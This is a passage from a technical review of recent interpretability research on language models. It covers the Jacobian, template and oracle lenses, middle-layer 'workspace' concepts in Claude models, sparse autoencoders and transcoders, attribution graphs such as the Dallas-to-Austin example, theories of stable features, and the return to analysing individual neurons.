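| Prediction ensembling | Turn these features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear about halfway and peak at about 85 per cent of the depth |
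| Residual sharpening | Remove whatever would blur the prediction | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

One measure of local attention is the share that goes to the previous five tokens. This share was highest in the early layers, where attention heads also contributed more to the residual stream relative to MLPs. In one early head of Pythia 2.8B, the last token of a four-token word attended most strongly to the first. This fits the evidence that models combine the pieces of split words in early layers, though local attention could equally help with grammar or common phrases.

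The feature engineering stage matters most for abstract concepts, but the evidence for it comes largely from other studies. Lad and colleagues also caution that the stages overlap and describe averages over many tokens, so individual tokens may not follow them.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The logit lens reads every layer as if it used the coordinates of the last one, which works well near the output and poorly further down. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for the difference in coordinates. The method has three steps:

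1. For a vector *h* at layer ℓ and position *t*, calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would alter the final-layer vectors at *t* and at every later position. Each matrix of these derivatives is a Jacobian.
2. Average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. This leaves one fixed matrix *J* for each layer.
3. Multiply the vector to be read by *J*, rescale the result, and multiply it by the unembedding matrix *W*<sub>U</sub> to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

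$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Suppose the unembedding vector for "spider" is (0, 1), but a middle layer represents spiders as (1, 0), which later layers convert to (0, 1). The logit lens multiplies (1, 0) by (0, 1) and gives "spider" a score of 0. The Jacobian lens first applies the conversion

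$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

and gives it a score of 1. The logit lens is the special case in which *J* changes nothing.

The tuned lens, an older alternative, also uses one map per layer but trains it to match the model's final prediction, so it tends to show the answer too soon. One question required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens's top token was already "red" 38 per cent of the way through the layers, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

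Averaging also determines what kind of concept the Jacobian lens can find. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, showed that the strength with which it registers a direction *v* is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert Jv \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here *a* is the average size of the effect that a small push along *v* has on the final vectors. The other two factors, both between 0 and 1, measure how consistent that effect is across later tokens (ρ<sub>τ</sub>) and across texts (ρ<sub>c</sub>). A document's topic changes slowly and scores high on ρ<sub>τ</sub>, while the current word's grammatical class scores low. The lens thus favours themes over grammar, even if a model represents both equally well.

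### Unspoken concepts in the middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. From about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model's layers, the lens often lists concepts that are neither in the text nor about to come next. In later layers, it mostly lists the next token. They call the 38 to 92 per cent range a workspace, after a neuroscience theory that a few contents at a time become available to many processes in the brain.

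Some readouts resemble themes. After the model had read eight animal names in a list, animal words dominated the readout, including names later in the list that it had not yet read. When the list switched to colours, the animal words disappeared from the readout almost at once. When the words were unrelated, the readout contained only about six of the words read so far at any point.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout contains "spider". To test whether the model uses this concept, the researchers measured how much of each vector lies along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", then exchanged the two amounts:

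$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

The columns of *V* are the two lens vectors, *V*<sup>+</sup> is its pseudoinverse, and σ swaps the two entries of *c*, leaving the rest of the vector the same. After this swap, Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions of this type, swaps produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

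Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17 per cent. This suggests that the model identifies the animal before it retrieves the number of legs. The experiment would prove little if the lens vector for "ant" already contained some of the answer "6", but the earlier effect makes that less likely.

Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers to separate questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between number words failed in all 48. The model may calculate with small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in directions that differ from the lens vectors.

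Lens vectors make up only a small part of a concept's representation, but that part affects the model's answers more than the rest does. Gurnee and colleagues built a separate vector for each unspoken concept by averaging over prompts that imply it in different ways. The part of this vector that they could rebuild from 25 lens vectors held 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they prevented the concept from re-entering the first part in later layers.

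Outside Anthropic, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested lens vectors in 19 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In all but one model, adding a word's lens vector halfway through the network made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for 92 to 100 per cent of words. This confirms that the vectors influence the output of many models, but not that those models use them in intermediate steps.

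### What models do without these concepts

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens the model was already likely to produce next, to affect its reasoning more than its choice of words. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance on summarizing, translating and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

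Sonnet 4.5 was about as good as before at classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences were grammatical, finding answers in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, also lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that survive. Recall did survive on multiple-choice questions, but scores fell sharply on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the fact itself.

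A model can also use the same information through its lens vectors for some tasks and without them for others. When researchers swapped the "Spanish" lens vector for the "French" one in prompts about a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted it.

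Removing the lens vectors changed most next-token predictions in ordinary text far less than it changed answers to two-step questions. Average accuracy on ordinary text is therefore a poor test of abstract concepts. The result also weakens conclusions from experiments that delete or swap layers, because the damage could fall on the few predictions that depend on abstract concepts.

The predictions that did change include some of the closest evidence so far about themes. One example required the topic of a clinical paper, and another required the historical setting of a speech. Without the lens vectors, the model continued both passages fluently but generically. However, these are selected examples, and the researchers did not trace how the sentences of either passage contributed to its theme.

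### The unreadable first third

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these layers may not yet contain concepts the model could put into words, or may contain them in a form the lens fails to capture.

An experiment that doesn't depend on the lens suggests that something does change at this depth. The researchers blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the resulting vector moved gradually from one country to the other. From about 38 per cent of the depth, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. Since every name was a single token, this shows the model settling on an interpretation rather than combining several tokens into a name.

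There is also evidence that the lens misses things. Kaplan and colleagues recovered whole words from vectors only about a fifth of the way through the layers of Llama-2-7b, though that model is much smaller and older than Sonnet 4.5.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, attribute the lens's failure in early layers to approximation error. They treat the lens as a linear prediction of the average final vector at later positions. A linear map becomes less accurate as the number of layers in between grows. A second error can arise because the lens averages derivatives, which gives the best linear prediction only if the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution. In Qwen3-8B, both kinds of error were largest in the early layers. Using only the 10 to 20 per cent of positions with the strongest effects improved the readouts.

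Ostrow and colleagues object that real transformer vectors are far from Gaussian. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) compared the averaged derivatives with the best linear prediction for single layers of small models. Their cosine similarity was only 0.44, against 0.98 for artificial Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance. The lens can still find directions that affect the output, but we should not treat it as the best linear reading of a layer.

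### Concepts without a token of their own

Each lens vector corresponds to one token in the vocabulary. When Sonnet 4.5 uses "photosynthesis" as an intermediate step without writing it, the lens can show only the fragment "phot". A concept such as prompt injection appears as two separate words that a person has to connect. Some abstract concepts may have no short name.

Gurnee and colleagues' template lens gives longer words vectors of their own. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word but stop before it. The researchers average the model's vectors at the end of these passages and calculate

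$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where μ<sub>w</sub> is the average for the word *w*, μ is the average for all words, Σ is their covariance and λ is a small constant. The result is a direction that separates contexts leading to *w* from the others.

On 126 questions whose unstated intermediate steps were words of one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens did sharply worse as the words got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Replacing the "Tchaikovsky" template with the "Beethoven" one changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

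The oracle lens, a version that takes more compute, trains a model to describe a vector in short phrases. For one piece of faulty code, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating", which describes the error more precisely than a list of single words could. The phrases accounted for 31 per cent of the variance in Haiku 4.5's vectors, after rescaling to even out the variance between directions.

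Longer labels don't solve the binding problem. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens treats a vector as an unordered collection of concepts, and that a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how these relate. This agrees with Dawlah and colleagues' finding that the part of the vector the lens reads contains almost no information about who did what to whom.

### Away from the vocabulary

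Oskin argues that models benefit from keeping intermediate results out of the directions that the unembedding uses to predict the next token. Attention averages information from several positions, so if that information included next-token predictions, the average would blur them together.

Oskin trained nine models of the same design as the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and 125 million parameters, of which five were usable. In those five, the attention output pointed 75 to 96 degrees away from the final prediction at every layer. The MLP outputs stayed at about 85 degrees until the last four layers, then fell to about 55 degrees. The token that the model finally predicted ranked first in the logit lens from layer 9.2 onward on average, but at 39 per cent of positions it did so only at the last layer.

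Angles near 90 degrees are weak evidence by themselves, since unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. A more informative experiment applied a 10-degree rotation towards the unembedding directions to the vectors that attention copies. This raised the prediction error 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector and attention did no averaging, the two rotations raised the error by almost the same amount (a ratio of 1.05).

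The control shows that the damage comes from mixing positions, but not that models have to work this way. Oskin also trained models under a penalty that pushed every layer towards the final prediction, and the six usable ones performed almost as well as normal models on the benchmarks tested. The arrangement was wasteful, because their attention and MLP outputs were enormous and nearly cancelled out.

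These results are compatible with readable concepts in Sonnet 4.5. The lens vectors account for at most a tenth of the variance in a layer of that model, so most of the layer's content is outside the readable part. But Oskin's angles describe everything a layer writes rather than particular concepts, and the models Oskin studied are far smaller than Claude.

### How many dimensions the layers use

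Researchers have also looked for the depth at which abstraction begins without translating vectors into words. Oskin measured the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors uses to a similar extent:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each λ is the variance along one direction. The ratio dropped to about 10 in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more in the last layer.

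*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found almost the opposite pattern with another measure, intrinsic dimension. This estimates how many numbers are needed to locate a vector among its neighbours, even if the vectors lie on a curved surface. Across 50,000 passages of 100 words each, intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers of every model tested. OLMo, Pythia and Qwen models had a second peak near the last layer.

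The two measures can give different results for the same vectors. If one direction has a variance of 100 and fifty others have a variance of 1 each, the participation ratio is 150² / (100² + 50), or about 2.2, although the vectors vary in 51 directions. A few dominant directions could therefore give a middle layer a low participation ratio even if its vectors vary in many directions. The models and texts also differ, so the conflict may have other causes.

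Earlier studies interpreted the middle peak in intrinsic dimension as the point where abstract information about meaning and grammar emerges. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) supports this indirectly. It used language models' vectors for image captions to predict activity in higher visual areas of the human brain, and vectors from layers after the peak gave the best predictions. However, we cannot tell which concepts a layer contains from its intrinsic dimension.

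### When a concept is available and how it forms

For the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the Jacobian lens shows the intermediate results in Opus 4.5 in the order the calculation requires. The number 21 reaches the top of the lens's list first, 42 follows about 8 per cent of the model's depth later, and 49 appears in the final layers. Patching confirmed that each number matters at about the depth where it appears. These results don't explain how the model computes 21 from 4 and 17.

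A concept may also form well before it becomes readable. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places, although no numbers appeared in the readout. When asked how many characters a line had, it gave the right number, which then also appeared in the readout. The model evidently tracked the length in both cases. A concept has therefore formed by the first layer where it is readable, but it may have formed earlier.

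Gurnee and colleagues identified attention heads that copy concepts in the readable part of a vector from one position to another. When they disabled the top 1 per cent of these heads, 67 per cent of the leading tokens stayed in place at the most affected layers, compared with 86 per cent when they disabled random heads. They have not found the mechanism that brings a concept into the readable part. A head that copies "spider" from one position to another may not have helped derive it from "spins webs".

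Oskin points out that decoding a vector cannot show whether a model added the answer or rotated earlier content into it, because the finished vector is the same either way. Comparing layers can help distinguish the two. Between layers 8 and 11 of the small models, the best rotation explained only 38 per cent of the change, and the vectors grew to 1.74 times their length, whereas rotation leaves length unchanged. The model must have added most of the answer, and attributing the final scores to individual components showed that the last few MLPs supplied nearly all of it.

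## Breaking the computation into features and neurons

A readout such as "spider" shows that a model has formed a concept, but not which components formed it or what they formed it from. Researchers have therefore tried to rewrite the computation as a graph, with readable parts as nodes and their effects on each other as connections. In 2025 the parts were mostly features that a second network learned. In 2026 several groups returned to using the model's own neurons, which are more readable than most researchers had believed. With either kind of graph, researchers can trace the intermediate steps behind a single answer, but they have not yet found a general rule for how the parts combine.

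### Learning a dictionary of features

Researchers turned away from neurons because many of them fire on several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition. For example, two neurons can hold three features if the features have the directions

$$f_1 = (1,\,0),\qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

When only the first feature is active, taking the dot product of the vector with each of the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A function that sets negative numbers to zero then leaves only the first feature. When the first two features are active together, each registers at half strength, so the scheme works well only if features are rarely active together. The first neuron helps represent all three features, so someone who studied it alone would see it involved in three unrelated things.

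A 2023 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread recalls that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves when the useful features are rare in the training data. If large models do the same, researchers have to find the directions before they can study the parts. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's vector *x* as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

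$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Each number in *z* is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is its direction. Training brings the copy as close as possible to *x* while keeping nearly all of *z* at zero, either through a penalty or by allowing only the *k* strongest features. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

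A sparse autoencoder breaks up a vector the model has already computed, but it does not describe the step that produced it. A transcoder has the same form but learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Each of its features therefore does part of the MLP's computation, detecting a pattern in the residual stream and adding a vector in response. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers. *Circuit Tracing*, on the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes how to substitute such a transcoder for a model's MLPs and trace the steps of the resulting replacement model.

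### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Their transcoder had 30 million features across all layers. To study how the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they built an attribution graph:

1. They ran the model on the prompt and recorded which transcoder features were active at each token.
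2. They fixed the attention weights at the values from this run. Wherever the transcoder's output differed from the real MLP's, they added an error node to make up the difference.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the scores of the possible next tokens.
4. They removed the weak nodes and connections, and grouped features with similar meanings by hand.

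With the attention weights fixed, each contribution is the strength of the earlier feature multiplied by a constant. In the simplified graph, features for "Dallas" promote features for "Texas". Features for "capital" promote a group that Lindsey and colleagues call "say a capital", because its features make the names of capitals more likely as the next token. "Texas" and "say a capital" then both promote "say Austin". The model uses a shortcut to "Austin" alongside these two steps.

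The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it output something other than a capital. When the researchers suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento".

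Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, which makes the tests more convincing. However, their technique holds the layers before a chosen point at the altered values, so some effects on other features follow from the method itself. They regard changes in the model's answer as the best evidence.

The operation that turns a state into its capital must be at least partly shared between states, since it still worked when California was swapped in from another prompt. When the researchers inserted features for places that are not US states, they sometimes had to activate those features more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism.

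The graph itself contains less information about how "Texas" and "say a capital" combine. Suppose "say Austin" fires with the strength

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(T + C - \theta)$$

where *T* and *C* are the strengths of the other two groups. With a threshold θ of 1.5, the feature fires when both are 1 but not when either is missing. With a threshold of 0.5, either one is enough. The graph for this prompt would have the same two arrows with the same weights in both cases, although one feature computes "and" and the other computes "or". To distinguish them, researchers have to suppress one input at a time or look up the threshold in the transcoder's weights. Even then, they have a rule for one feature of the replacement model.

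Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. One limit is the transcoder's dictionary of features. When the model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Changing those features at the line break changed the last word of the second line. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

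### Why information moves between positions

Information about Dallas has to reach the last token before the model can answer. An attribution graph shows this movement as connections between positions. It does not explain why an attention head at "is" attended to "Dallas", because the graph takes the attention weights as fixed inputs.

This omission matters little if the prompt contains only one city, but much more for binding. In the stories about Bob's beer and Carla's coffee, the model finds the right drink by matching markers of order, and this matching happens in the attention scores. A graph with fixed attention would show "coffee" arriving at the last token but leave out the step that selected it over "beer".

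In principle, researchers can break up an attention score in the same way as an MLP. Suppose that the vectors at positions *i* and *j* are sums of features with strengths *z* and directions *d*. Apart from the rescaling, the score is then a sum over pairs of features:

$$s_{ij} = x_i W x_j^\top = \sum_a\sum_b z_{i,a}\,z_{j,b}\;\big(d_a W d_b^\top\big)$$

The part in brackets measures how strongly one feature at the attending position matches another at the position it attends to. Kamoda and colleagues applied a formula of this type to GPT-2's embeddings to explain why "iens" attends to "sap". Researchers at Anthropic later extended attribution graphs by breaking attention scores into pairs of features.

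This shows which features matched in a single head, but it makes the explanation much longer. With 50 active features at each of two positions, there are 2,500 pairs for every head. The softmax then compares the score with those of all other positions, so fully explaining why a head attended to "Dallas" also requires explaining why it did not attend more to "capital". Researchers also have to summarize these pairs across many prompts to reach a description like "find the place named in the question".

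### Features that split

The parts may also be artefacts of the dictionary. When researchers train a larger sparse autoencoder on the same vectors, a broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. In a related effect called absorption, a broad feature stops firing on cases that a narrower one covers. Even two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values learn partly different features. If a graph's nodes depend on the autoencoder's size and starting values, the graph may reflect those choices as much as it reflects the model.

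*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) traces splitting to the training objective, which favours features that can switch off independently. Features for "animal" and "dog" don't meet this condition, because the "animal" feature is always active when the "dog" feature is.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that stable features exist despite this. They assume that a model's vector for a text *x* is a sum of a few features from a fixed but possibly enormous set:

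$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

They call these features atoms and prove that, under certain conditions, no equally economical set describes the same vectors. A dictionary with room for only *m* of the *M* atoms might be expected to fill up with mixtures. Their recovery principle states that it still finds the common ones. It guarantees that a well-trained dictionary includes atom *i* if

$$p_i \;\ge\; C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

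where *p* is the share of texts in which an atom is active, the atoms are in order of frequency and *C* is a constant. An atom must therefore be common compared with everything the dictionary has no room for.

They imagine a person whose window looks out on a tree beside a sidewalk. With a very small vocabulary, this person might invent one word, "sidewalktree", for the combination. But describing a tree in a field would then take a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", which makes as many words as naming the tree and the sidewalk separately. Common concepts that sometimes occur alone therefore tend to get their own entries.

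Peng and colleagues derived three predictions from the theory. They tested them with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on text vectors from two embedding models by Google and Nvidia.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Many features of a small dictionary recur in all larger ones | Compare 4,096 features with five larger dictionaries | 73% and 69% of directions recur in all five |
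| Dictionaries trained on different texts share features | Compare dictionaries of 16,384 features, for example with and without Wikipedia data | 26–59% of directions match |
| Large enough dictionaries contain both broad and narrow features | Look for known hierarchies of spelling, geography and species | Recovery is best with 65,536 or 131,072 features |

For comparison, they tested principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which vectors vary most. At most 15 per cent of its directions matched between different sets of texts, and usually almost none did. Similar data alone therefore does not explain the overlap between dictionaries. However, a match requires a cosine similarity of only 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees between the two directions.

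The third prediction is the most surprising, because it implies that a broad feature lost to splitting should return as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues observed this for words that begin with "a". In the smallest dictionary, one feature detected nearly all of them, including 96 per cent of those that begin with "ab". With 2,048 features, it detected only 24 per cent of the "ab" words, because a separate feature detected them instead. In the largest dictionaries, the broad feature recovered.

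But the larger dictionaries could also use up to 128 features at once, compared with 32 for the smaller ones. When the researchers raised the smaller dictionaries' limit to 128, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active features. This means the lost features returned partly because of the higher limit, not just the larger size.

If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of atoms that the theorem guarantees will be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. Peng and colleagues found far more stable features than this, which fits their theory but could fit others too. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders and other methods can give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. A comparison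 with an untrained embedding model would show how much of the stability comes from the texts.

Even stable parts would not solve the binding problem. Peng and colleagues give the example of a headline in which Djokovic overwhelms Nadal to win Wimbledon. The features they list for it, such as the two players and a decisive victory, would be the same if Nadal had won, unless each player has separate atoms as winner and as loser. Peng and colleagues also tested vectors that each represent a whole text, so their results do not show that the layers of a language model compute with the same atoms.

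### The return to neurons

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how a fairly small model recalls the sport an athlete plays. They traced the lookup to early MLPs at the last token of the athlete's name, but many neurons contributed to it, and they could not explain how these neurons together turned the name into the sport. Part of the difficulty is that no rule connects "Michael Jordan" to basketball, so a full explanation might be almost as long as a list of athletes and their sports.

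Results like this encouraged researchers to use learned features instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Many used the MLP's output to the stream, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that matrix and a more accurate way of estimating each neuron's effect.

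They tested this on sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", after which the verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". In Llama 3.1 8B, they kept the neurons that seemed most important and set the rest to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Circuits built from the MLP's outputs had to be about 100 times larger, and those built from sparse autoencoders were no smaller than the neuron circuits.

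They also repeated the Dallas experiment with the instruction-following version of this model. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked by hand 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful. These formed the same six groups as the features in Claude. Because of the hand-picking and the loose labels, such as a neuron in the "Dallas" group that responds mainly to Houston, the agreement is less striking than it sounds.

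The interventions are better evidence. Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's answer in a way that matched the group's label. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital. The researchers had found, without a learned dictionary, a neuron that the model needs for the second of the two steps. But they too fixed the attention weights when they traced the circuit, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

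Neurons have one clear advantage for anyone looking for a rule, because the model's weights define exactly what each of them computes. In most current models, a neuron has two input vectors, *g* and *u*, and one output vector, *w*. It adds

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)\;w$$

to the stream, where SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones. If *g* · *x* is 3 and *u* · *x* is 2, the neuron's activation is about 5.7. If *u* · *x* is 0, the activation is 0 however large the other number is. A single neuron can therefore respond to a combination of two properties. What remains unclear is which properties those are, since both numbers depend on everything that earlier components have written.

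In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire addressed this question for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this model has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent.

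They then traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single pattern of connections, or one pattern that mattered far more than the rest. Neurons with more than one pattern had only a few. One neuron, for instance, deals with Colorado and occasionally with tornadoes.

AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the researchers then tested. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's activation on each token. When the researchers replaced a neuron with the estimates of its strong activations, they repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing it. The descriptions are more than labels, because they can be used to predict when a neuron fires, but they need not state how earlier neurons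 combine to make it fire.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured sparsity in 23 open models by counting the neurons each needed per token when all were allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38 to 22 per cent as the models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models are thus sparser in relative terms, but anyone trying to follow their computation has more neurons to examine.

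The team also found that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that processes every token. If we count that expert's neurons, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. Average error on ordinary text is also a weak test of composition, as the experiments with the Jacobian lens showed.

### Neurons with offshoots

Goodfire's work drew wide attention through Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published a month earlier. Cammarata proposes that a seemingly arbitrary mixture in a neuron usually reflects how the neuron developed. In one example, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this process recursive generalization. Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

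The essay also revisits the image model in which researchers first described superposition. The model's best-known neuron responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Cammarata's new explanation is that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata also retrained the model with a more modern architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost zero to 99 to 100 per cent.

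For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two signs, or poles, separately. Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in an older model. The difference comes partly from better tools and partly from different thresholds for what counts as one job. Cammarata notes that the figures depend on such thresholds and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

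Recursive generalization is one of the few ideas here about why parts combine as they do. It suggests that a neuron's present meaning developed through small extensions of earlier ones, so the neuron's changes during training explain a grouping that the finished network does not. So far, though, it explains groupings only after the fact. People can find a chain of associations between many pairs of things, and someone who didn't know the step between "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them no more related than a random pair. To control for this, raters could look for links in both real and shuffled pairs without knowing which is which.

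According to the same news report, Christopher Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside leading models. His claim is compatible with Cammarata's audit, because a person could label every neuron and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them work together.

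### What neurons write to the stream

Most earlier studies interpreted neurons by the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead used the Jacobian lens to interpret the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The two subjects are otherwise unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds a vector that the lens decodes as "John".

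Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The example shows why this figure can be so low even if many neurons respond to unrelated texts. The two Johns share only a name, so this neuron represents a word the model may write rather than a person. The lens is biased towards meanings of this kind. It also misses most information about roles, so it would not reveal a neuron that mixes roles.

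They also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network when moved to other layers. This makes a graph of neurons easier to read, since a later neuron can respond to "Texas" in much the same form whichever layer wrote it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used output vectors to steer models about as well as trained methods did.

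They also returned to the problem that had stopped Nanda and colleagues. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which confirms that facts are spread out. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so their contributions can be interpreted individually. This is an advance on 2023, when the spread seemed to rule out an explanation. It still only describes what each neuron contributes to an answer that is already known. Predicting the answer from the neurons would also require knowing how the name activates this particular set.

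Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, built MLPs to store facts. They calculated the weights directly from a list of facts instead of training them, and a transformer block can use the resulting MLP to recall those facts. Picking one of *F* possible answers takes about log *F* bits, so storing *F* facts takes on the order of *F* log *F* bits. Their MLPs store facts at this optimal rate, as trained language models approximately do.

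A Hebbian memory stores each association by adding the product of a key and a value to the same shared weights. Facts can therefore be distributed across the weights and still be stored and retrieved by a simple rule. This does not prove that trained MLPs use this rule. The memory also starts with a key for each name, which a language model first has to compose from tokens.

### What would settle the dispute over superposition

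A model can have readable neurons and still use superposition. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, which all write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. Even if every neuron stood for exactly one concept, their output vectors would have to overlap, because there are 112 neurons for each dimension. The dictionaries of Peng and colleagues support the same conclusion for text vectors, since the dictionaries contain far more stable features than the vectors have dimensions.

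Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, therefore expects this kind of compression in the stream but not among the neurons, because the stream needs it more and interference would add too much noise if both used it. Linsefors also cites results from a method for breaking a model's weights into components, which showed fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, some of the dispute disappears, because the two sides are describing different parts of the model.

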